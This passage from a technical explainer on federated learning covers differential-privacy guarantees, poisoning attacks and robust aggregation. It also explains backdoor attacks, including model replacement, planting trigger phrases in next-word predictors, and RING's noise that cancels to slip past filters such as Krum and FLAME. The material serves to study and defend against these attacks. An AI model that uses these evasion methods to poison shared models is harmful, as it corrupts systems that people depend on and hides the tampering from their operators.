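At ε = 8 and a false-positive rate of 1%, an attacker could find practically every member without violating the guarantee. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the limit is 3% of members, which is still more than the 2.2% that LiRA found on CIFAR-10 with no defence.

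The limit holds even if the attacker uses poisoning, and nothing anyone later does with the model can weaken it. It also restricts how accurately anyone can rebuild a record. It does not stop the model from revealing general facts. If the Swedish model had learned that long hospital stays predict readmission, people could apply that finding to a patient who was never in the data.

The same definition can be used to check defences that consist of "adding noise". If a defence meets the definition, a test on equal numbers of members and non-members can be right at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of the time, which is 73% at ε = 1. In Mo and colleagues' experiments, the attack was about 89% accurate on the Texas records despite a defence labelled DP. That noise cannot have guaranteed an ε much below 2 for individual records.

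### Clipping and noise in federated training

To satisfy the definition, a federation has to limit each client's influence and then hide what remains under noise. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues at Google did this in 2017 with DP-FedAvg, which changes an ordinary round as follows:

1. The server picks clients at random, and each trains on its own data as usual.
2. Each client's update Δ is clipped. If its length exceeds a limit C, the client or the server multiplies it by C / ‖Δ‖, which shortens the update but keeps its direction.
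3. The server adds up the clipped updates. Adding or removing one client can now change the total by at most C.
4. The server adds random noise with a standard deviation of z × C to every entry of the total, where z sets the strength of the protection.
5. It divides by the number of clients and changes the model by the result.

The three taxi firms had updates of +3, +2 and +1. Clipping with C = 2 changes these to +2, +2 and +1, and their plain average is 1.67. If z = 1, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 2, or 0.67 after division by three, so it could hide much of what the firms have learned. With 3,000 firms, the noise in the average would have a standard deviation of only 0.0007. DP therefore reduces accuracy much less for phone networks with thousands of clients per round than for five hospitals.

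Hospitals can instead limit the influence of each patient. Each hospital clips each patient's gradients and adds noise before sending anything. This protects patients but does not hide which hospitals took part.

DP-FedAvg's privacy guarantee depends partly on choosing clients at random, because an attacker then cannot be sure that a given phone was in a given round. Real phones take part when they are charging and on wi-fi, so the choice isn't truly random. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues at Google solved this in 2021 with DP-FTRL ("follow the regularised leader"), which needs no random selection.

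DP-FTRL adds noise to blocks of rounds. For example, the total for rounds 1 to 7 is the sum of blocks 1–4, 5–6 and 7, each with its own noise. Over 1,024 rounds, any running total needs at most ten blocks. If each round had separate noise instead, a total could include 1,024 noise terms. Each update appears in up to 11 blocks, so each block needs 11 times the noise variance to give the same protection. The total's noise variance is therefore at most 110 times that of a single round's noise, roughly a tenth of the maximum with separate noise. The operator also has to limit how often the same phone takes part.

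### Who adds the noise

The clients or the server can add the noise. In the table, s is the standard deviation of the noise needed to hide one client's clipped update, and n is the number of clients.

| Form of DP | Who adds noise | Whom a client has to trust | Noise in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Each client adds enough to hide its own update | Only its own device and software | s/√n |
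| Central | The server adds it to the total | The server, to clip correctly, add the noise and not misuse the updates | s/n |
| Distributed | Each client adds a small share, and secure aggregation hides the individual updates | Enough other clients, to add their shares | s/n |

With 10,000 clients, local DP leaves 100 times as much noise in the average as central DP. Distributed DP is in principle about as accurate as central DP, and clients don't have to trust the server with their individual updates. However, a server can bypass this protection by inventing the other clients. Google used distributed DP for Android's text-selection feature.

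Central DP protects people from everyone who sees only the released models, including participants who see the model from every round. It offers no protection from the server unless the server can prove that it adds the noise.

### The guarantees for Google's keyboard

Google's published figures for its Gboard keyboard are for central DP, and the unit of protection is the device. The guarantee covers everything one phone contributes to training, so someone who types on two phones has weaker protection.

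In *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022), a post on Google's research blog, McMahan and Thakurta reported ε = 8.9 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for a Spanish next-word model trained with DP-FTRL. Xu, Zhang and colleagues gave a range for more than twenty Gboard models in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023). They used another scale, ρ (rho), which is easier to add up over several computations, and reported values between 0.2 and 2. The Spanish model's ρ was 0.81. A standard formula converts ρ into a valid ε:

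$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho\,\ln(1/\delta)}$$

With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the range corresponds to ε between about 4.5 and 15.6. For the Spanish model, the formula gives 9.4, and a tighter calculation gives the published 8.9.

These values look weak in the table of limits, but a single pair of ε and δ discards much of what is known about the noise. DP-FTRL uses Gaussian noise, for which the exact trade-off is

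$$\text{TPR} \le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}) + \sqrt{2\rho}\right)$$

At a false-positive rate of 1%, this limits the attacker to finding about 15% of the devices that took part in training the Spanish model. Across the published range, the limit runs from 4.5% to 37%. This protection is much weaker than ε = 1 would provide, but much stronger than ε = 8.9 seems to provide, which would let the attacker find nearly 100% of the devices.

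### Is a large epsilon worth having?

Researchers who accept a large ε cite how well such models withstand attacks in tests. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024), carefully tuned DP training did better than all the defences without a formal guarantee that it was compared with, even though its ε was too large for its own guarantee to mean anything. Clipping with only a little noise apparently reduces a model's dependence on unusual records.

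Measured and formal protection differ because the formal limit holds even against an attacker who knows every other record and sees every intermediate model, while a typical outsider can only query the finished model.

Critics reply that a measurement covers only the attacks someone tried. Mo and colleagues' results support this, because a model that looked fairly safe from an observer, at 58%, was highly vulnerable to a participant who poisoned the training. A better attack could achieve more than past ones have, up to the limit the guarantee allows.

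Knolle and colleagues also found evidence against relying on very weak guarantees. Risk fell for all patients as ε became smaller, but preventing the attacks took stronger protection than earlier work had suggested. At ε = 1, some patients' risk exceeded the guaranteed limit because the guarantee covered single records and many patients had several. In the worst case, a patient with five records has a guarantee of only ε = 5, so hospitals need a guarantee that covers all of a patient's records together.

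A large ε is therefore worth having, but operators should describe it as a tested defence, not a guarantee. The test should measure the risk to individuals and include attackers who poison the training. The Gboard figures show that operators could also settle part of the argument by publishing the full trade-off for their noise.

How much DP reduces accuracy is harder to judge. Knolle and colleagues cite work in which DP models performed almost as well as unprotected ones, but they also consider some conflict between privacy and performance inevitable, particularly for rare diseases. A model may have to memorise unusual cases to diagnose similar ones, and DP limits this memorisation. Accuracy could therefore fall only slightly on average but sharply for under-represented patients, who also face the highest privacy risk without DP.

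### Why retraining uses up the budget

Each new model trained on the same people's data reveals a little more about them. Someone who compares an old version with a new one may also learn whose data was added. Nasr and colleagues gave an attacker the versions of a model from before and after fine-tuning, and the attacker correctly told original records from added ones 58% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

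Under DP, the values of ρ for successive training runs add up, and the total is often called the privacy budget. The table shows how the total would grow if an operator repeatedly retrained a model on the same phones' data, each time with the Spanish model's ρ of 0.81. The ε column uses the simple conversion with δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

| Training runs | Total ρ | ε | Highest TPR at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
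| 1 | 0.81 | 9.4 | 15% |
| 4 | 3.24 | 20.5 | 59% |
| 12 | 9.72 | 39.6 | 98% |

After a year of monthly updates, the formal protection would be almost gone. To keep twelve runs within the privacy budget of one, the operator would need about 3.5 times as much noise in each run. Deleting old models from the server does not restore the budget, because participants may have kept their copies.

The additional privacy loss applies only to people whose data the operator uses again. Earlier clients lose no further privacy if the operator trains on new clients, returns to an older model, or adjusts the current one with public data. An operator who may need to retrain after an attack should keep part of the privacy budget in reserve, or plan repairs that do not use the clients' data.

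## Can a few dishonest participants spoil the model?

A malicious client can replace its update with whatever numbers do the most harm. In untargeted poisoning, the attacker does this to make the model less accurate for everybody, rather than to plant a backdoor. Researchers agree that one dishonest client can ruin a plain average of the updates, but disagree about how much damage attackers could do to a real federation that takes simple precautions.

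### One client against an average

Suppose ten clients each send a single number as their update. Nine honest clients send 1 and the tenth sends −91. The average is (9 − 91) / 10 = −8.2, so the model moves about eight times as far as the honest clients intended, in the opposite direction. The median, the middle value when the numbers are sorted, is still 1.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single client can do this to any weighted average. If the attacker knows the honest updates and wants the average to equal U, it sends U times the number of clients, minus the sum of the honest updates. For U = −8.2, this gives 10 × (−8.2) − 9 = −91. The same calculation works separately for every weight in a network. An attacker who doesn't know the other updates cannot hit an exact target, but can still send an enormous number. Blanchard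 and colleagues call such clients Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a participant that may behave in any way, whether through malice or a fault.

The easiest remedy is norm bounding, in which the server clips long updates. With a maximum length of 2, the −91 becomes −2 and the average becomes 0.7. The attacker still pulls the model in the wrong direction, but the limit restricts how far. Differentially private training also clips updates, so a federation that uses it may already have this protection.

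### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Other rules replace the average itself. Suppose five honest clients send 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, and two attackers each send −20. The honest average is 3.4, but the average of all seven is −3.3.

- **Coordinate-wise median.** For each weight, the server takes the middle value, which here is 2.
- **Trimmed mean.** For each weight, the server discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Discarding two at each end leaves 1, 2 and 3, which average 2.
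- **Krum.** The server picks the one update that lies closest to its neighbours, which here is 3.

Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum. If there are n clients and the server allows for f dishonest ones, each update V_i gets the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

where N(i) contains the n − f − 2 other updates nearest to V_i. The server uses the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest. With n = 7 and f = 2, each update has three neighbours. The update 3 scores 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, which is the lowest. The attackers' updates are identical, so the distance between them is zero, but each also needs two honest neighbours, and its score is 925.

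Krum scores each update by its distance to only its nearest neighbours, because attackers could collude to beat a rule that used the distances to all the updates. All but one of them could send very distant updates, which would drag the overall average away from the honest ones. The last attacker could then send that average, and the rule would select it because the average always has the smallest total squared distance to the whole set.

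*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, lists how many dishonest clients each rule tolerates in theory.

| Rule | Condition | Dishonest clients tolerated out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2f + 1 < n | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | 2f + 1 < n | 4 |
| Krum | 2f + 2 < n | 3 |
| Bulyan, which uses Krum to make a shortlist and then averages the values nearest the median | 4f + 3 ≤ n | 1 |
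| FLTrust | The server has clean data of its own | No fixed limit |

FLTrust does not need an honest majority. In each round, the server trains on a small dataset that it trusts, which gives it an update g₀ for comparison. A client's trust score S_i is the cosine of the angle between its update g_i and g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server rescales all the updates to the length of g₀ and takes their weighted average:

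$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_i S_i} \sum_i S_i\, \frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\, g_i$$

An update that points away from g₀ therefore has no effect, and a very long one has no more influence than a short one. However, it is hard to find suitable data without the clients' records. *FedGraM* (2025) describes a later defence of this kind with looser requirements for the server's dataset.

The guarantees for the other four rules assume that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, so their updates differ only by chance. Krum's proof also requires those differences to be small relative to the true gradient. With ten clients, two of them dishonest, Blanchard and colleagues' condition requires the true gradient to be more than six times as long as the typical error in one client's estimate of it. Larger batches reduce the error, but the gradient shrinks as the model approaches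 its best weights, so the condition is likely to fail late in training.

### When honest clients hold different data

Clients in a real federation rarely hold the same kind of data. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which about half the clients send 1 and the rest send −1. The average is close to 0, but the median and Krum both return 1 or −1, so they ignore nearly half the clients even though every client is honest.

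The same thing happened when they trained a digit classifier with 20 honest clients that held different digits, some much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. The models trained with Krum and the median had largely learned only the most common digits. A medical federation might similarly produce a model that fails on rare diseases that only one hospital treats.

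An attacker can exploit this without sending anything abnormal. In Karimireddy and colleagues' mimic attack, the dishonest clients all copy one honest client, so that client's data seems more common than it is. No filter can tell the copies from the original. With five dishonest clients out of 25, accuracy fell to 64.3% with the median and 37.3% with Krum, while plain averaging reached 92.7%.

These failures reflect a more general limit. An unusual update may come from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data, and the server cannot always tell which. Let δ be the share of dishonest clients, and let ζ² measure how much the honest clients' gradients differ from their average. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that for any training method, there are cases in which the final model x̂ satisfies

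$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla f(\hat{x}) \rVert^2 \ge c\,\delta\,\zeta^2$$

where f is the average loss over the honest clients and c is a positive constant. At the best possible weights the gradient would be zero, so the model stays some distance from them. More training does not help. The limit disappears only if there are no attackers or the honest clients all have the same gradients.

The proof covers the worst case, and Karimireddy and colleagues also describe a way around it. If a model is flexible enough to fit every honest client's data at once, all the honest gradients shrink towards zero as training succeeds, and an attacker's update begins to stand out. They proved that training can then reach the best weights if the share of attackers is small enough, and they expect most realistic networks to have this flexibility. This would not help if two hospitals labelled the same kind of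 scan differently, because no model could fit both. A very flexible model may also put more patients at risk of membership inference, as Knolle and colleagues found with larger medical models.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a practical fix. The server shuffles the clients, averages their updates in small groups and applies a robust rule to the group averages, which resemble each other more than the original updates. With groups of two, accuracy under the mimic attack rose to 78.6% for the median and 53.2% for Krum. But a dishonest client corrupts its group's average, so one bad client out of ten becomes one bad group out of five. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that the groups are more alike only on average, and an unlucky shuffle can leave them as different as the clients were.

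### Small deviations that add up

A robust rule limits how far attackers can move the model in one round, but they can still push it slightly in the same direction every round. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg showed this in 2019 with an attack called A Little Is Enough.

Suppose ten of 50 clients are dishonest. For each weight, they estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest updates, and all ten send μ − 0.25σ. If the honest values follow a bell curve, about 16 of the 40 honest clients will send a lower value. Those 16 and the ten attackers make up 26 of the 50 clients, a majority, so the median equals the attackers' value.

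The same update can also pass Krum. If the honest clients' deviations are independent, the squared distance between two honest updates is typically 2σ² per weight. The attackers' update is near the centre, so its squared distance from an honest update is only about 1.06σ², and it tends to get a lower score than any honest update. The shift is only a quarter of a standard deviation, but the honest mean for a weight is often smaller than that, in which case the shift can reverse the direction in which the weight moves. Because the shift is constant, it accumulates over many rounds, while chance errors largely cancel out.

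Later attacks look for the largest deviation that a defence will accept. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2020) pushed malicious updates in the opposite direction to the honest average, as far as the server's rule would allow. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) designed an attack, MinMax, that works even if the attacker does not know the rule. It keeps the malicious update's distance from every honest update within the largest distance between any two honest updates. The attacker therefore has more room when clients' data is varied, because their honest updates differ more.

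Zhang and colleagues tested all three attacks. The table gives the accuracy, averaged over the defences, when clients held different data and sent one gradient per round.

| Attack | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 63.0% |
| A Little Is Enough | 31.6% | 57.7% |
| Fang and colleagues | 45.9% | 29.1% |
| MinMax | 27.6% | 49.9% |

No attack was the strongest on both tasks. When clients took several local steps on CIFAR-10, as they do in most real federations, A Little Is Enough and MinMax did almost no harm, leaving accuracy at 73.3% and 71.7%. Fang and colleagues' attack still reduced it to 54.8%. Most of these attacks assume that the attackers can see the honest updates, whereas real attackers would have to estimate them from their own data.

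### How many phones could an attacker control?

Early studies of untargeted poisoning typically simulated 50 to 100 clients, all taking part in every round, with 20% to 50% of them dishonest. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that these conditions are unrealistic for phones. To control a quarter of the roughly one billion installations of Google's Gboard keyboard, an attacker would need 250 million devices. Two of the four researchers work at Google, and the other two invented MinMax.

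They simulated between 1,000 and 34,000 clients, with 25 or 50 taking part in each round. They assumed that an attacker could corrupt the data on at most 0.1% of phones, for instance by swapping labels. To send arbitrary updates, the attacker would have to break into the phones and evade security checks, so they assumed this was possible on at most 0.01% of phones. They also assumed that the operator already keeps out fake accounts.

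They designed a stronger attack, which trains the model to do worse on honest data, then scales the resulting update to do as much damage as the server's rule allows. Even so, the model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy at these shares under each of three rules: norm bounding, Multi-Krum (which averages several of the updates that Krum ranks highest) and the trimmed mean. The same was true in most tests with 1% of clients compromised. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% compromised, the model lost less than five points under norm bounding and nothing under the other two rules.

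They concluded that norm bounding is enough for phones. It needs about as much computation as plain averaging, whereas Krum has to compare every pair of updates, or 12.5 million pairs for 5,000 clients. When every client was honest, norm bounding and the trimmed mean matched the plain average's 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, while the median reached 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%.

Their more surprising claim is that plain averaging is also highly robust. With 0.01% of clients sending arbitrary updates, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 76.4% on shopping records. For handwritten characters, the paper reports a drop in accuracy of ten points in one place and about two in another.

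These figures need care because they record the best accuracy the model reached in any round. Against plain averaging, the attackers sent updates so large that selecting one compromised client once was enough to destroy the model. In the handwriting test, with 50 clients per round, such a client should first be selected after about 200 rounds on average, and at least once in 92% of 500-round runs. After a collapse, an operator would get the reported accuracy only by noticing the damage and returning to an earlier version. The risk grows with the size of the round, and with 5,000 phones, the top of Avent and colleagues' range, about 39% of rounds would include a compromised one. The case for plain averaging is therefore weak, since it depends on the luck of never selecting a compromised client, while the case for norm bounding does not.

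How realistic the assumed shares are also depends on the size of the federation. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate the price of a phone at about $25. In an app with a billion installations, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million, not including the cost of breaking into them or avoiding detection. In an app with 10,000 users, the same share is a single phone, and 1% is 100 phones, which would cost $2,500. Developers of a small app therefore cannot assume that attackers will control only 0.01% of its clients, although the robust rules mostly worked at 1% too.

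Small losses of accuracy can matter too. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy instead of 85% may never find out, because nobody knows what honest training would have achieved. A competitor could profit from such an undetected loss.

### What later tests add

Newer work finds ways past robust rules. *XFED* (2026) presents an attack that does not require the dishonest clients to collude. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) studies federations in which each client adds noise to its own update. Its attacks are designed around the server's robust rule, and either significantly reduced accuracy or stopped the model from settling. Local noise may help such attackers because it makes honest updates more varied. These results show what crafted updates can do, whereas Shejwalkar and colleagues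 mainly argued that an attacker is likely to control few clients.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark compares defences more broadly. All clients took part in every round, which resembles a group of institutions more than a phone network. The table gives the average accuracy under eight attacks when clients took several local steps. Without an attack, average accuracy on MNIST was 98.5% when clients had similar data and 91.4% when their data differed. On CIFAR-10, it was between 72% and 75%.

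| Rule | MNIST, similar data | MNIST, different data | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 75.1 | 56.5 | 63.5 | 56.8 |
| Krum | 72.0 | 45.8 | 73.7 | 57.5 |
| Bucketing, then Krum | 45.9 | 29.5 | 54.3 | 44.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 75.1 | 48.8 | 64.1 | 64.3 |
| Median | 85.9 | 59.7 | 71.7 | 71.0 |
| DnC | 97.6 | 74.5 | 76.5 | 75.4 |
| FLTrust | 93.3 | 90.8 | 72.7 | 70.8 |

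DnC, another defence by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes those furthest along it. Only DnC and FLTrust did well throughout, and FLTrust had the advantage of a server dataset that resembled the clients' data. Contrary to Karimireddy and colleagues' results, bucketing did worse than plain averaging on both tasks, possibly because it increased the dishonest share beyond what Krum can tolerate.

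Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no defence is robust when clients hold different data. The MNIST results fit that conclusion better than the CIFAR-10 results, where the median and DnC lost little or nothing. But the averages include weak attacks, and a real attacker would choose the strongest attack against the rule in use. Raj P V and colleagues warn that studies in this field use such different datasets, attacks and measures that their results are hard to compare.

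### Federations of a few institutions

The reassuring figures for phones do not apply to hospitals or companies, where one bad member in a group of ten is already 10%. Krum needs at least five members to tolerate a bad one. With only two members, as in the Swedish project, there is no majority to rely on.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it impractical to poison the updates of such a federation, because its members are bound by contracts and maintain their software professionally, but they did not test this claim. They tested only institutions that unknowingly collected corrupted data from some of their customers or patients, and found no effect even with plain averaging. In their most concentrated example, all the corrupted data went to one of 50 institutions.

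Contracts may well deter sabotage, but they don't prevent faults. A hospital that exports its labels in the wrong order will send harmful updates without meaning to. Contracts also work as a deterrent only if the other members can trace damage to the member responsible. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, argues that tracing damage is harder than in centralised training because the raw data stay hidden, honest members differ from one another, and privacy protections limit what anyone can inspect.

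Institutions also tend to federate because their data differ, and robust rules are least reliable when data differ. A rule strict enough to exclude a faulty hospital may also exclude the only one that treats a particular group of patients. FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority, but it may give that hospital's honest updates low trust scores if the server's dataset lacks such patients. In a federation of only ten members, people could investigate an unusual update before accepting or rejecting it. But the server would need access to each member's update, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

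## Can hidden backdoors be kept out?

A backdoor changes a model's answers only on inputs that the attacker chose. Testing the model on ordinary examples can reveal lost accuracy, but an operator who doesn't know the attacker's inputs has no obvious way to test for a backdoor. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) taught an image classifier to label cars with racing stripes as birds, without making it less accurate overall. They also made a next-word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Planting ten such sentences at once lowered the predictor's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

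These are semantic backdoors, triggered by a natural feature of the input. Other backdoors need someone to add an artificial mark to each input, such as a white square in the corner of a picture, but a semantic backdoor can go off without the attacker doing anything further. If a car's sign reader had learned to treat a certain advertisement as a stop sign, every car running that model would make the mistake at every billboard that showed it.

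### Replacing the model in a single round

The attacker first trains its own copy of the model on a mix of ordinary and backdoored examples. If it sends the result unchanged, averaging dilutes the backdoor and later rounds soon erase it. In model replacement, the attacker enlarges its change to make up for the averaging. Let G be the current shared model, X the model the attacker wants and m the number of equally weighted clients in the round. The attacker sends

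$$\tilde{L} = G + m\,(X - G)$$

Suppose ten clients take part, one weight is 3, and the attacker wants it to be 3.5. The attacker sends a change of +5 instead of +0.5. Late in training, the honest clients' changes largely cancel out, so the average change is about 5/10 = 0.5 and the weight becomes about 3.5. If the honest changes add up to 0.3 instead, the weight becomes 3.53. The attacker gets close to its target without seeing anyone else's update.

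Limiting the size of updates helps because the attack depends on enlarging one. If the server cuts every change to at most 0.5, the attacker moves the weight by only 0.05, a tenth of the intended distance. The attacker would then need about ten rounds, and honest training could undo some of the change between rounds.

In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 pictures and Reddit posts, with no limit on the size of updates, one malicious client could plant a backdoor in a single round. The backdoor worked almost every time immediately after the attack. When the attacker controlled several clients and waited for the server to select them, 8 out of about 80,000 were enough for an average success rate of 50% on the word-prediction task. That is 0.01% of clients, the most that Shejwalkar and colleagues thought an attacker could realistically take over in a large phone network. They found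 that such attackers do little harm under norm bounding, but they measured harm by overall accuracy, which a backdoor does not change.

### Smaller changes and rarer inputs

An attacker who knows the size limit can enlarge its change up to that limit. It can also add a penalty during training that keeps its model close to what the server's detector treats as normal. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor could work well even when the attacker enlarged the change too little to replace the whole model.

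Later attacks make each malicious update less conspicuous or the backdoor harder to erase. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, describe three of them:

- The distributed backdoor attack splits a trigger pattern into pieces, and each malicious client trains on one piece.
- Edge-case attacks use rare inputs that honest clients are unlikely to have, so little honest training contradicts the backdoor.
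- Neurotoxin concentrates the backdoor in weights that honest clients seldom change.

Backdoors triggered by rare inputs also need smaller updates. In the Reddit test, making the model predict "delicious" after "is" required an update of length 53, but making it do so after the much rarer "tastes" required only 27.

### How long a backdoor lasts

Bagdasaryan and colleagues followed the models for 95 rounds after a single attack. The backdoors weakened gradually, but at very different speeds. Green cars faded faster than cars in front of striped walls, probably because honest clients had more pictures that resembled green cars. One of the weaker word backdoors still worked after more than 20 rounds. In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted at the start soon disappeared, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time.

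Some image backdoors also weakened and then recovered as honest training continued, so a backdoor may remain even if a suspected trigger fails to work in one test.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as less realistic in practice than steady poisoning by several clients, and says a lone attacker's backdoor may disappear over later rounds. But the backdoor only has to survive until the operator releases a version of the model, so one inserted shortly before a release needs to last only a short time.

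### Limits, filters and inspection

**Size limits with noise** gave only partial protection when Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested them with 1,000 clients per round. When the attacker controlled 50 of those clients, some backdoors still worked, although five of the ten trigger sentences needed a larger change than the limit allowed. Settings strict enough to stop the attack also made the word predictor much less accurate.

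**Filters** compare clients' updates and remove the suspicious ones. FLAME (2022) groups updates by direction and discards the outliers, then clips the rest to their median length and adds a little noise. *FedSurrogate* (2026) describes a filter that keeps most of a flagged client's model but replaces its most critical layers with those of a similar, trusted client. This limits the loss when the filter flags an honest client by mistake, but doesn't help when it misses a malicious one.

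Robust aggregation rules can make a backdoor easier to plant. Krum selects the single update closest to its neighbours instead of averaging all the updates, so if an attacker submits several copies of a backdoored model that is close to the current one, the server may adopt it.

**Inspection** means checking how a model behaves. DeepSight, for instance, compares the predictions of clients' models on extra data, while FLShield has clients test candidate models on their own data and vote. But if only the attacker has pictures containing the trigger, the honest clients' tests may all miss the backdoor. Neural Cleanse looks for artificial marks that change a classifier's answers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that it works only for image classifiers with few classes, whereas their word predictor chose among 50,000 words.

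An operator who uses secure aggregation can examine only the combined model, and cannot tell which client changed it.

### Combining a filter with fine-tuning

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that most defences work against only some strengths of attack. They measure strength by δ, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Filters and size limits work best when δ is large, while fine-tuning the combined model on clean data works best when δ is small, because a weakly planted backdoor is easy to overwrite.

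An attacker facing only a filter therefore makes its update just ordinary enough to pass, while one facing only fine-tuning makes its update so strong that removing the backdoor would ruin the model. Suppose a filter stops every attack stronger than δ₁ and fine-tuning removes every backdoor weaker than δ₂. Using both leaves no gap if δ₂ is at least as large as δ₁. The researchers conjecture that pairs of defences meeting this condition exist, but have not proved it.

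The idea was tested on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious. The attacker knew the defence and its settings, and saw all the honest updates before sending its own. The table shows how many malicious clients the attacker needed to break each defence, with the backdoor's success rate in brackets. Where eight were not enough, the rate is for the strongest attack tested.

| Defence | On its own | With fine-tuning added |
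|---|---|---|
| Norm bounding | 1 (90%) | 4 (68%) |
| Median of means (takes the median of group averages) | 2 (99.8%) | 2 (85%) |
| Krum | 1 (97%) | More than 8 (27%) |
| FLAME | 2 (56%) | More than 8 (14%) |
| Multi-Metrics (ranks updates by three measures of distance) | 4 (99%) | More than 8 (36%) |
| Fine-tuning | 1 (87%) | – |

Fenaux and colleagues call the three combinations that resisted eight attackers "undefeated", but they counted a defence as broken only if the backdoor worked at least half the time. A backdoor that worked in 36% of cases therefore counts as a failed attack. Simpler attacks, including Neurotoxin, mostly worked in only 3% to 4% of cases against the same combinations. The combinations also reduced ordinary accuracy from about 84% to between 75% and 80%. The results were similar when clients held different data and in tests on handwritten digits.

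The server needed 2,000 clean images for fine-tuning, nearly as many as an average client held. Five hospitals might be able to pool that many records, but that would defeat part of the purpose of federated learning.

The attacks on filters combined with fine-tuning may not have been the strongest possible. The researchers argue that the best attack on a filter is also the best attack on the combination, but this holds only if the size of the change, δ, determines whether a backdoor survives. Fine-tuning may erase some changes more easily than others of the same size, and an attacker could search for small, durable ones. The researchers also designed attacks on 13 defences but tested only seven defences, including their own fine-tuning method, so their claim to have broken 13 needs qualifying.

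### Hiding a backdoor in privacy noise

Differentially private training uses clipping and noise, so earlier researchers expected it to weaken backdoors as well. Li and colleagues showed in June 2026 that noise can instead help attackers avoid detection. They studied federations in which each client adds the noise itself, as hospitals might do to protect individual patients.

A malicious client that adds the noise looks much like an honest one, but the noise weakens its backdoor. If it leaves the noise out, the backdoor stays strong but the update may stand out. Li and colleagues' attack, RING, avoids this choice by having the malicious clients agree on noise that cancels when the server adds up their updates. Each of m attackers draws a random number z_j and adds

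$$\zeta_j = z_j - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k$$

If three attackers draw 4, 1 and −2, they subtract the average, 1, and add the results, 3, 0 and −3, to their updates. This noise looks random in each update but cancels when the updates are summed. Secure aggregation protects honest clients with masks that cancel in the same way.

In the main tests, the server selected 30 of 120 clients per round, and six of the 30 were malicious. Half the data on each malicious client carried the trigger. Across four datasets and six defences, including Krum and FLAME, RING's backdoors worked 90.3% of the time on average. The average was 57.5% for attackers who added ordinary noise and 51.9% for those who added none. On handwritten digits, the attack without noise worked only 11% of the time against FLAME. RING worked almost every time because FLAME kept 92% of the malicious updates and only 44% of the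 honest ones.

RING is less reliable when few malicious clients take part. If there are only two, they add exactly opposite noise, which some defences can spot. When clients joined at random and 10% were malicious, RING's success rate ranged from 81% to 98%. At 5%, it was lower and varied more between defences. Weaker privacy also meant less noise to conceal the attack. At ε = 10, Krum, FLAME and another filter, FreqFed, stopped the attack on the digits, but the other three defences did not.

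The results on the fourth dataset, tweets labelled positive or negative, matter less because they show that an attacker can steer a model that hardly works. The attacked models were right only 53% to 67% of the time, while random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

Li and colleagues also looked for countermeasures. Dropping updates at random reduced ordinary accuracy more than it reduced the attack's success. A strict deadline could exclude attackers who need extra time to coordinate, but would also exclude honest clients with slow devices. When the server added strong noise of its own, the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 42.5%, but accuracy on the digits also fell, from 88% to 11%, which is about the level of guessing.

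The attacker imitates noise that clients add, so the attack does not directly apply to systems such as Gboard, where clients add no noise and the published guarantees rely on noise from the server.

### What a privacy guarantee does limit

Privacy noise hides one person's contribution, but it does not necessarily hide a signal that many records share and that attackers repeat every round. In RING's setting, the privacy guarantee covers single records, but each malicious client can put the trigger in as many records as it likes. The server also cannot be sure that a malicious client clipped its gradients or added real noise.

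The guarantee is more useful when the server clips every client's whole update and adds the noise itself, because it then covers malicious clients too. According to Li and colleagues, Xie, Long and colleagues established certified robustness guarantees for differentially private federated learning in 2023. A simple limit of this kind follows from the definition of differential privacy. Let p₀ be the probability that training without any attackers would produce a model that gives the attacker's preferred answer to a particular input. If k malicious clients join and δ is small enough to ignore, the probability becomes at most

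$$p_k \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,p_0$$

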